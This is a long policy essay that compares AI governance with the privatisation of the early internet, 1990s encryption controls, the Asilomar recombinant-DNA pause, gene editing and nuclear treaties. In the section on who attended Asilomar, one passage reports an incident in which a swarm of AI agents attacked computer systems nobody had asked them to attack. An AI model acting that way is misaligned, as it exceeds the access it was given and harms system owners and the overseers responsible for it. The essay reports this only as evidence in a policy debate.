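The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research, set up NSFNET in 1985 to give university researchers access to five supercomputer sites. NSFNET became the backbone of the American internet, the long-distance network that joined smaller networks together. Vermeer recounts how the agency told its regional networks to find commercial customers, which lowered costs, and deliberately encouraged companies to build long-distance networks. Once they had, the agency no longer needed to run its own. It decommissioned the backbone on 30 April 1995 (Kende, 2015, *Happy Birthday, Backbone*). Harris and Gerich (1996) report in *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* that several backbones linked at new exchange points replaced it, and that the midnight shutdown went very smoothly.

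By then the public had a reason to go online. Researchers at the University of Illinois had used public money to develop and release Mosaic, a browser that could show pictures and text together. Kende writes that commercial use exploded after NSF stepped back, while NSF says it closed the backbone because commercial services were growing rapidly. Both are probably right, which would mean that the boom began before the government withdrew and that privatisation doesn't fully explain it.

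Also in 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. That gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write. But other parts of the act made it a crime to send indecent material to children online, until the Supreme Court struck them down in 1997.

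The Clinton White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* on 1 July 1997. It held that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Any necessary laws should be simple, predictable, suited to the internet's decentralised character and based on the same principles across borders. Clinton ordered the heads of all departments and agencies to follow these principles (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

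The drafters favored restraint for two main reasons. They thought the technology was changing so fast that regulations would be out of date before they took effect. They also saw other governments starting to tax and restrict online trade, and wanted to stop this before it became established. They still wanted governments to enforce contracts, protect copyright, prevent fraud and ensure competition. On electronic payments, they recommended watching experiments case by case "at this early stage", and added that government might later have to step in to protect consumers and keep the systems sound. For payments, at least, they saw restraint as a policy for a young technology, to be reconsidered as it matured.

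### The lesson for AI

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the 1990s argument in full at a hearing in May 2025. In the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he urges Congress to learn from "the dawn of the internet", when Washington's style of regulation was "intentionally and decisively a light touch". His examples are the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which contained the Communications Decency Act, and a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes that kept states from obstructing online trade. He credits these decisions with a surge in jobs and investment and, by 2000, five straight years of record productivity gains. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he found Cruz's remarks inspiring.

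Cruz based a bill on this lesson that September, the SANDBOX Act. As he describes it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, the act would let AI developers and users ask the government to waive or modify a federal regulation that hinders them. A waiver would last two years, and the applicant would have to agree to limit risks to health and consumers. Clinton's advisers had likewise wanted agencies to revise or remove old laws that hindered online commerce.

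The White House took a similar position in March 2026, when it asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Manatt, describes the plan as light-touch, although the plan's seven priorities include protecting children.

Some of Cruz's history is doubtful, though his conclusion doesn't depend on it. He dates light-touch regulation to the early 1990s, when public money still paid for the backbone, but the laws he cites passed in 1996 and 1998. A boom with five record years by 2000 would have begun in about 1995, so those laws may have prolonged it but can't have started it. He also says the tax moratorium lasted ten years. Congress originally passed it for three years and kept renewing it, and it covered only taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online trade. The ban on state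 AI laws that Republicans were trying to pass in 2025 was the one set at ten years, and it covered far more than tax.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz says that Europe chose a heavy-handed system of prior approval for the internet, and that this killed its technology industry. But the EU's main law on online services, passed in 2000, forbade member states to require prior authorisation for them, and it gave websites some protection from liability for what users posted. The EU had a data protection law from 1995, but its much stricter successor took effect only in 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant. Europe's shortage of large technology companies therefore owes a good deal to other things, such as less venture capital and a market split between many languages.

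The evidence that light regulation caused America's success is weaker than Cruz suggests, and even if he were right about the internet, that would be weak evidence about AI. This doesn't show that light regulation was a mistake. Licensing websites in 1995 would probably have done a lot of harm for little benefit.

### The 1970s and 1980s

Engineers on public contracts did most of the design work that companies inherited in 1995. Vermeer traces the ideas behind it to researchers at MIT, RAND and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who arrived at them independently between 1961 and 1967. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the details of TCP/IP, the set of rules that lets networks of different kinds exchange data. The Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the early development, and the government was also an important first customer. Officials mostly left technical decisions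 to the engineers, who settled them through memos called Requests for Comments, which anyone could read and answer.

Vermeer thinks the early internet may be a best case for a private-sector-led partnership with government, though he notes that it had drawbacks. A different design for the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numbers, might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet. Another drawback, for the US government, was that the engineers' standards body once refused its request to change the internet's protocols to make lawful wiretapping easier.

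Someone who compared AI with the internet of 1974 would want public money for research and would want people who worry about misuse to take part while the design is still open. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for something similar at the May 2025 hearing when she called for continued NSF funding and a bill on federal technical standards for AI. Those may be good ideas, but the comparison is hard to defend because nobody was making money from TCP/IP in 1974. AI companies already sell their systems to a very large public and guard the details of how they build them, so a government that wants to influence the design has to pay for that influence or pass laws to get it.

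In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), the Morris worm halted about 10 percent of the internet in under 24 hours, including university, government and military machines. The 10 percent is a rough estimate, since nobody knew exactly how many computers were connected. There was no emergency team or plan, and the Pentagon's research agency then had the first Computer Emergency Response Team set up to coordinate the response to such attacks. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* recommends investing in monitoring and stress tests for AI before a similar shock.

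That seems sensible, and it requires only a loose similarity between AI and the internet of 1988. It also doesn't conflict much with light-touch regulation. Congress had made unauthorised access to certain computers a crime in 1986, and a court convicted Morris under that law, so what was missing in 1988 was the ability to respond. The federal government built that ability without regulating network companies, and seven years later it still handed the backbone over to them. But waiting for the first incident was tolerable in 1988 because the worm did no lasting damage to the machines it stopped, and people who worry about AI mostly doubt that waiting will be tolerable again.

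### Regret over social media

By the late 2010s many people who had admired the hands-off policy had begun to doubt it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2022 the EU added the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children. Congress passed nothing comparable. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but never received a House vote, according to Wake Up To Politics' *Congress Never Regulated Social Media*.

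Several senators now treat that record as a reason to act on AI. In 2023 Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* quoted Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, as saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media". Mark Warner of Virginia introduced six AI bills in July 2026 with a speech that his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). "We largely stood on the sidelines as social media reshaped our politics," he said, and Congress must not repeat that mistake. His proposals include mandatory security testing for the most advanced models and a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation. Cantwell takes the same view in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*. She led the opposition to the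 ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

Republicans say similar things, at least about children. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama complained on CNN that Congress had talked for years without acting, and that social media and AI companies both put profits over people, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Joins CNN's State of the Union*. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill by Senator Richard Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley that would ban AI companions for minors. In his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, Blumenthal drew the lesson that social media companies could not be relied on to regulate themselves. Even Cruz uses both dates. On the same occasions in 2025 when he praised Clinton's light touch,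 he promoted a bill to keep children under 13 off social media and to stop companies from using algorithms to push content to anyone under 17.

These senators don't say in which year Congress should have acted, and the year matters. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. That July the House voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries that received federal internet subsidies restrict social networks, because members were worried about sexual predators. The Senate never passed the bill, which would have done little about addictive design or recommendation algorithms, the main complaints of most critics now. By 2018 people understood those problems better, but the companies were rich enough to fight back and billions of people used their products. This pattern is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The witnesses at Cantwell's hearing wanted Congress to act early on AI companions. One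 witness, the psychologist Jean Twenge, was more worried about AI companions than about social media, but acknowledged that there was less research on them because they are so new.

The regret argument is more precise about Section 230. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that courts read the law much more broadly than Congress intended, so it came to protect companies' algorithms and product designs. The group's president, Brad Carson, told the Senate that "broad immunities for emerging industries rarely age well". Courts have recently begun to find ways around the law. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* describes American rulings that treat addictive features as defective products, and a European ruling that denies immunity to services that apply algorithms to the content they transmit. Juries in Los Angeles and Santa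 Fe recently found Meta and YouTube liable for harming young people.

Section 230 may not protect a chatbot, since the company's own model writes the answers. Carson worries that Congress will write a new immunity for AI while the industry is young and later be unwilling to repeal it. One remedy is an expiry date, which the tax moratorium had and Section 230 did not. Cruz's two-year waivers are closer to the moratorium in this respect. A temporary rule lets Congress apply the lesson of 1997 now and reconsider when it knows more, although Congress can also keep renewing it.

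Politicians can combine the two lessons in a single bill. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed one federal rulebook for AI that would also require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care" in designing their systems, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Voters seem to prefer the later lesson. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. But the Kids Online Safety Act also had a big majority in favor of doing something.

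### Encryption in the 1990s

American policy in 1995 was only partly hands-off. The government classified strong encryption, which online shopping depends on, as a munition and required companies to get permission to export it.

Until the 1970s the government had made and used nearly all encryption. Then, as Vermeer recounts, academics with NSF funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would no longer be able to read them. It tried and failed to get the NSF to stop paying for the research. An engineering society received a warning that its cryptography symposium would violate the arms-export rules. The press found out, the agency looked as if it was harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA tried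 talking to universities instead, and both sides agreed that it could review some research for security reasons, within limits.

The agreement broke down in the 1990s as a large market for encryption developed among banks, hospitals and online shops. Companies could not sell products above a certain strength abroad unless they kept a spare key for the authorities, so many sold a weak version overseas. In August 1995, the month the browser company Netscape went public, a French researcher took about eight days to break a message protected by the export version of its encryption. A National Academies report concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. At the end of that year the government took commercial encryption off the munitions list, but it kept most of the restrictions until court cases and pressure from Congress helped end them in about 2000.

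Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption around the world. But determined users got it anyway, and those were likely the people the NSA cared most about. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The policy also left people less safe, because engineers had built the option of weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards. In 2023, researchers were still finding related security holes in emergency-service radios. Many technologists still distrust the NSA.

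At the 2025 hearing, Cruz attacked a Biden administration rule on exports of AI chips and model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because it would have pushed foreign customers towards China. The encryption case supports him fairly well on weights, since anyone who has the file can copy it, as with encryption software. It supports him much less on chips, because Vermeer finds that governments control physical goods far more successfully than information, and an advanced chip is expensive and can be made by only a few factories.

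### Is AI still as small as the internet was in 1995?

Government Technology's *Déjà Vu* quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton School professor who worked on internet policy for the Federal Communications Commission in 1994. He says that the hype and investment feel familiar but the scale does not. Investors valued Netscape in the billions when it went public, and OpenAI was already worth more than a hundred times as much. OpenAI also had 800 million weekly users three years after it launched ChatGPT, and Werbach says, "We had nothing like that with the Internet."

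The gap in users has widened since he spoke. Altman said in May 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion. According to Kende, the whole internet had 16 million users in 1995. That was about one person in 350, whereas about one in seven now uses a single AI company's products every week. There is also a large gap in company value. Netscape was worth between two and three billion dollars after its first day of trading, while an employee share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Value is a poorer guide because it mostly reflects investors' hopes. Netscape lost its market to Microsoft, and AOL bought it within four years.

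User numbers also have a flaw. David Fletcher, Utah's former chief technology officer, remarks in the same article that people had to buy a computer and put up with a slow telephone connection to use the early internet. ChatGPT reached people who already had phones and broadband. Its user numbers therefore indicate how many people a product can affect, but they are much weaker evidence of how mature the technology is or how much people use it.

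The number of people affected, however, matters a good deal for regulation. A badly designed website in 1995 could harm a few thousand people before anyone noticed, while a company can change a popular chatbot for hundreds of millions in a day. The internet did not reach 1.2 billion users until 2006 or 2007, just after Facebook opened to the public, so by number of users AI is closer to the internet of those years than to that of 1995. Clinton's advisers also relied on widespread competition to protect consumers, which is harder to count on when a few companies build the leading models.

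AI's scale is also a reason to avoid bad rules, since a clumsy law would now deprive far more people of something useful. The point Clinton's advisers made about speed applies more strongly to AI than it did to the internet. A senator who wants light regulation would do better to rely on the argument about speed than on the idea that AI is a fragile young industry, which was true of the web in 1995 but is hard to believe of OpenAI.

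## Biotechnology at Asilomar and afterwards

People who hope AI developers will restrain themselves look to biotechnology rather than to nuclear or internet history, which mostly concern what governments did. In 1974 molecular biologists called for a halt to some of their own experiments until they could discuss the risks, and as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. But in 2018, after several years of similar appeals, a scientist in China announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Someone who compares AI with biotechnology in 1974 will have more faith in a voluntary pause than someone who compares it with biotechnology in 2018.

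### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The obvious next step was to put the new molecule into living bacteria. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to warn him how dangerous this would be, and after talking to colleagues Berg decided not to do it.

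At first, few people could have repeated Berg's work, because it took many enzymes and the skill to use them. That changed in 1973, when Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and others joined DNA by a much simpler method and got bacteria to copy it. Biologists who heard Boyer describe the method at a conference that June were excited, then worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists who wrote in for the materials were planning the kind of experiment that Berg had given up.

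The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and to stop linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Other work with animal DNA could continue, with care. The committee admitted that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

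*Time* magazine compared the letter to the physicists' 1939 appeal for secrecy, which failed within months. Many biologists protested the letter in 1974, but they stopped the experiments it asked them to pause.

### From the meeting to the rules

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. A few lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed any restrictions. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that he heckled that nobody could measure the risks. That was true, and the organisers more or less conceded it. On the last evening a law professor explained what might happen to scientists if their experiments hurt someone. The talk frightened the audience and seems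 to have helped them agree on recommendations the next day.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they would go through air locks, shower on the way out and incinerate the exhaust air from their safety cabinets. The organisers thought biological barriers, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, would help most. They wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments, such as copying DNA from very dangerous pathogens. They recommended starting with strict precautions and changing them as people learned more.

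NIH then turned these principles into detailed rules. According to its press release (NIH, 1976), it issued them on 23 June 1976 and applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors the same day. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* dates them to July. That date probably comes from the *Federal Register*, which printed them on 7 July, as Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, recorded that year. The two-week difference matters less than the sixteen months that one funder took after the meeting to write rules on which the scientists had already agreed in outline. The leading AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

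NIH made its guidelines stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At first, the rules applied only to research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies later agreed to apply them to the scientists they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Companies followed the rules voluntarily, as they were never required to comply.

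In the summer of 1976, while Harvard was planning a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments in the city. It appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, which recommended early in 1977 that the research go ahead with some extra precautions. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA but passed none. Within a few years scientists had made a huge number of recombinant molecules without serious harm, and NIH relaxed its rules. By the mid-1990s most such experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them.

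### Whether Asilomar was a success

Katja Grace (2015) interviewed Berg, the biologist David Baltimore and others for *The Asilomar Conference*, to find out whether the meeting deserves its reputation. She finds that the scientists achieved their immediate goals. Everyone observed the pause, the meeting reached agreement, and laboratories followed the rules. The scientists also learned to handle microbes more safely, which they badly needed to do because many had come from chemistry. But the meeting probably averted no disaster, because the dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that in 1975.

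It is harder to say whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. They would have helped somewhat, though the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than people thought. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. These precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation. People who worry about extinction from AI should therefore be careful about citing Asilomar. It shows that scientists can adopt moderate precautions, but provides little evidence about whether those would be enough.

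Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped for much longer if the research had looked worse. They wanted to get back to work and to keep outsiders from regulating them. They tended to think other people's experiments were risky and their own were safe. Pollack, whose warning had started the debate, admitted he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. Cohen and Boyer complained afterwards that people at the meeting had been afraid to disagree with the organisers.

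The scientists at Asilomar were also responding to experiments they could have done the following week. Grace finds little sign that anyone there was preparing for dangers fifteen years away. Asilomar is better evidence that researchers will stop when a hazard is immediate than that they will stop early because of what their field may become.

### Why the pause held

Very few people could do this work in 1974. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the small number made it possible to keep things more or less under control. Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the new method, signed the letter, so the people best able to move ahead quickly had publicly promised not to.

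The question was also narrow. Berg and Baltimore kept the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons off the agenda, and both believe the meeting succeeded largely because it stuck to science. People who disagree about whether anyone should redesign human beings can still agree on laboratory safety precautions. But leaving weapons out was also a weakness. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme despite the new Biological Weapons Convention, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. Historians who say that everyone observed the pause can therefore only mean everyone whose work was visible.

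Little money was at stake, because nobody had yet found a practical use for recombinant DNA. But some companies sent scientists to the meeting, and a few weeks beforehand Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on the new technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. Berg later warned that scientists must agree on rules with the public early, because it is too late once companies dominate the research.

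Berg's warning may be too strong. Grace reports that companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had good reasons to comply and more money for safety. Commercial pressure is probably a much bigger obstacle to stopping research than to making it more careful.

It also helped that the pause lasted only about seven months, covered only certain experiments and ended with a meeting. The researchers had some reason to fear that Congress would impose something worse if they refused.

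AI today meets some of these conditions better than others. The chips cost so much that only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, so few parties would have to agree. But those companies have far more to lose from stopping than Berg did, and the questions people want them to settle range from computer security to the future of work.

### Gene editing from 2013 to 2019

Early in 2013 several teams showed that CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for editing genes, worked in human cells. Doctors might one day use it to change an embryo's genes, and the child would pass those changes on to later generations. In January 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore met in Napa, California, and then publicly discouraged anyone from trying this in patients. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes the meeting as a revised version of Asilomar that gave more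 room to ethicists. That December an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money and deliberately avoided oversight, and a court sent him to prison in December 2019. A group of prominent scientists called for a formal worldwide pause on making edited babies only in March 2019, four years after the Napa meeting and four months after He's announcement.

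The 2015 appeals were less specific than the 1974 letter. Berg's committee listed the experiments it wanted to stop and asked for a meeting within months. The 2015 summit set conditions but no date, and a determined scientist could persuade himself that he had met them. NIH could also have withdrawn funding from a laboratory that broke its rules, but no funder had that power over He Jiankui.

Still, restraint did not fail completely. Thousands of laboratories had the tools by 2018, but He Jiankui is the only scientist known to have produced edited babies in those years. That would be a very good record for many technologies. Whether it would be good enough for AI depends on how much harm one developer can do. If a single company could lose control of a system that then caused a catastrophe, the restraint of all the others wouldn't help much.

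### The anniversary in 2025

Doubts about repeating Asilomar long predate the edited babies. At a workshop for the meeting's twenty-fifth anniversary, participants, including several of the original organisers, agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology. The fight over genetically modified food had divided people too deeply for consensus, and too many scientists now had money at stake.

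About 300 people from six continents gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Many were young researchers, and social scientists, activists and artists also attended. Imperiale said that the tools had become so cheap and widespread that it was hard to imagine such a meeting happening again. He also thinks the stakes are higher now, and that researchers shouldn't be the only people with a say. Cobb, who attended, reports that the organisers could not get a single conclusion, or even one statement on each theme. The participants instead published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only about 30 people. They barely discussed editing human embryos.

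One of their subjects does resemble recombinant DNA in 1974. Biologists may eventually be able to build "mirror life", microbes made of mirror images of natural molecules, and people and animals might have no immune defence against them. Nobody can make such a microbe yet, let alone sell one. Dozens of leading researchers have already warned about the danger, and some have called for a moratorium. So in 2025 biology contained one technology at roughly the stage of 1974 and others long past it, and the year alone is little help in judging whether a pause is realistic.

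Cobb concludes that people must debate a technology before it becomes commercial. He thinks it is already too late to do much about AI until the harm becomes overwhelming. That seems too gloomy, given how carefully companies followed the NIH guidelines, but he may well be right that it is too late to stop AI.

### Who was in the room

Critics of Asilomar mainly object that the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided how dangerous the experiments were. Blue and Hogan argue that the scientists reduced a question about what society wants from genetic engineering to one about laboratory safety. This left the public with no role except to learn what the experts had decided.

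Defenders reply that the narrow scope made agreement possible. Berg and Baltimore point out that a similar process for stem cells failed because that dispute was about values. Berg also thinks that inviting so many journalists kept Asilomar from looking like a secret meeting and earned the scientists a good deal of trust. The public did get some say later, when NIH held open meetings and consulted people from law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment before issuing its guidelines.

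A small group of experts can call a pause quickly, and in 1974 speed was useful. It is less clear why the same group should have set the terms for ending it. The Cambridge board, most of whose members had no scientific training, also let the research continue, which suggests that the scientists had less to fear from the public than they supposed.

Blue and Hogan think that the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, repeated the fault when it held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar in January 2017, which produced 23 voluntary principles. Wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI led the conference, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the 1975 meeting. Leading critics of the industry were absent. Blue and Hogan also object that the principles dwell on a speculative superintelligence and neglect known harms such as surveillance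 and discrimination.

They are persuasive about who was missing. Their objection to speculation was a fair description of the evidence in 2017, but it is less persuasive now that the risk is no longer only potential. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt.

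### Pausing AI in 2023 and 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months and use the time to develop safety rules with outside experts. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but none of the leading companies stopped. Blue and Hogan think the proposal never had much chance, because a pause conflicts with the companies' pursuit of profit.

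Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, raises a different objection. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

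The history of Asilomar only partly supports Amodei. The biologists learned very little about the hazards during their pause, but they developed containment rules and a plan to breed safer bacteria, and both were useful even so. AI companies could likewise have spent six months of 2023 agreeing on how to test models and protect them from theft. But Amodei is right that a pause needs a purpose, and Berg's committee stated the purpose of its pause more precisely than the 2023 letter did.

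Anthropic went some way towards a pause in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he wants to slow it down. He calls the delay very substantial, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

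It is a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it may do little to slow AI down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His median estimate is that it will delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he suspects that this is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues. The company also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland thinks this would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development.

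These figures come from a very uncertain model, and what they measure was not the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones nothing.

The biologists of 1974 had an easier task because the danger they feared came from particular experiments, which they could stop. A training run is only one of many things that bring dangerous AI closer, and a company that delays one while its rivals continue prevents very little. To do what Berg's committee did, the leading companies would have to agree on which work to halt and for how long. Amodei wants them to coordinate, but he notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Competition law, which did not hinder the biologists, is presumably part of the difficulty.

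## Separating a technology's maturity from the politics of its time

When American biologists called for a pause in 1974, their technique was new and few people had used it. That same year, Congress passed the National Research Act after the press had exposed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, which left Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis, as Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before*. The biologists may have been careful because the technique was new, or because they could see that Congress was ready to regulate research. The date alone can't settle which, because it determines both the technology's maturity and the politics around it.

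Comparisons with 1946 can also confuse a technology's maturity with the politics of its time, because the atomic bomb was a year old and the Cold War was beginning. If the Baruch Plan failed because the technology was young, governments could reasonably wait for AI to mature before trying something similar. If it failed because Washington and Moscow distrusted each other, waiting will help only if Washington and Beijing come to trust each other more. If they do, they could reach an agreement while AI is still young.

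### What was peculiar to the 1940s

Zaidi and Dafoe separate maturity from politics better than most writers on the subject. They list the ways nuclear technology differs from AI separately from the ways the 1940s differ from the present. The second list begins with the catastrophic war that had just ended. The world had also seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas a future technology may do no visible harm before governments try to control it. The negotiating powers had recently been allies, but their political and economic systems were incompatible, so each tended to gain at the other's expense. They also knew less about each other than the great powers do now.

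Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers have less reason to see their relations as zero-sum. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), makes that harder to believe.

Some features of the 1940s don't fit neatly into either list. The ruined cities showed what the technology could do, but people had that evidence only because the bomb was used in a war. Technology can also change the politics. The mutual vulnerability that may have made the NPT possible came from two decades of work on bombs, missiles and submarines. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back, and that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. So the superpowers probably found it easier to agree as nuclear technology matured,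 but it would be risky to assume that the same will happen with AI.

Their warning that the 1940s are a single observation matters especially here because they also judge that the failure of 1946 was overdetermined. American and Soviet expectations were far apart, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. Aidinoff and Kaiser also point to the news in February 1946 that a Soviet cipher clerk had defected and that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The timing of a clerk's defection has nothing to do with how advanced a technology is. If the politics were enough to defeat the plan, its failure is very weak evidence about whether a young technology is hard to control, since nobody tried under better conditions.

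The timing supports Röhrlich's objection to the idea that the shock of Hiroshima led to non-proliferation. The talks failed in 1946, when the shock was fresh, and states didn't begin to sign the NPT until 23 years after the bombing. Röhrlich also finds that Eisenhower proposed the IAEA partly to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks and to turn the public's attention away from bombs. States adopted the rules they could agree on, which were often not the most foolproof.

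The shock did help radical proposals get considered. Similarly, a disaster would probably lead to a wave of proposals for an AI treaty, whose adoption would still depend on what the main powers wanted.

### Different technologies in the same few years

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare technologies of different ages under roughly the same politics. Between 1967 and 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for three such technologies.

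The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, in orbit and on the Moon, and bans military bases on the Moon. Space flight was then less than ten years old, only three countries had launched a satellite on their own rockets, and nobody had walked on the Moon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968, when nuclear weapons were 23 years old and the superpowers had thousands of them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, which were older still. Japan had spread plague in Chinese towns during the Second World War, and the United States had run its own biological weapons programme from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in 1969.

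If a technology had to reach a certain stage before states could agree about it, three agreements in five years on technologies this different would be surprising. Politics is the more likely explanation, since the superpowers wanted agreements after the Cuban Missile Crisis and reached several.

But the same politics did not produce agreement on everything. Britain proposed in 1968 to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because chemical weapons were more useful to armies and a ban on them would need inspection. States did not sign a convention against chemical weapons until 1993. In August 1968 the United States first tested a missile that could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Although this technology was then very new, the arms limitation agreement of 1972 did not restrict it, and both superpowers later deployed thousands of these warheads.

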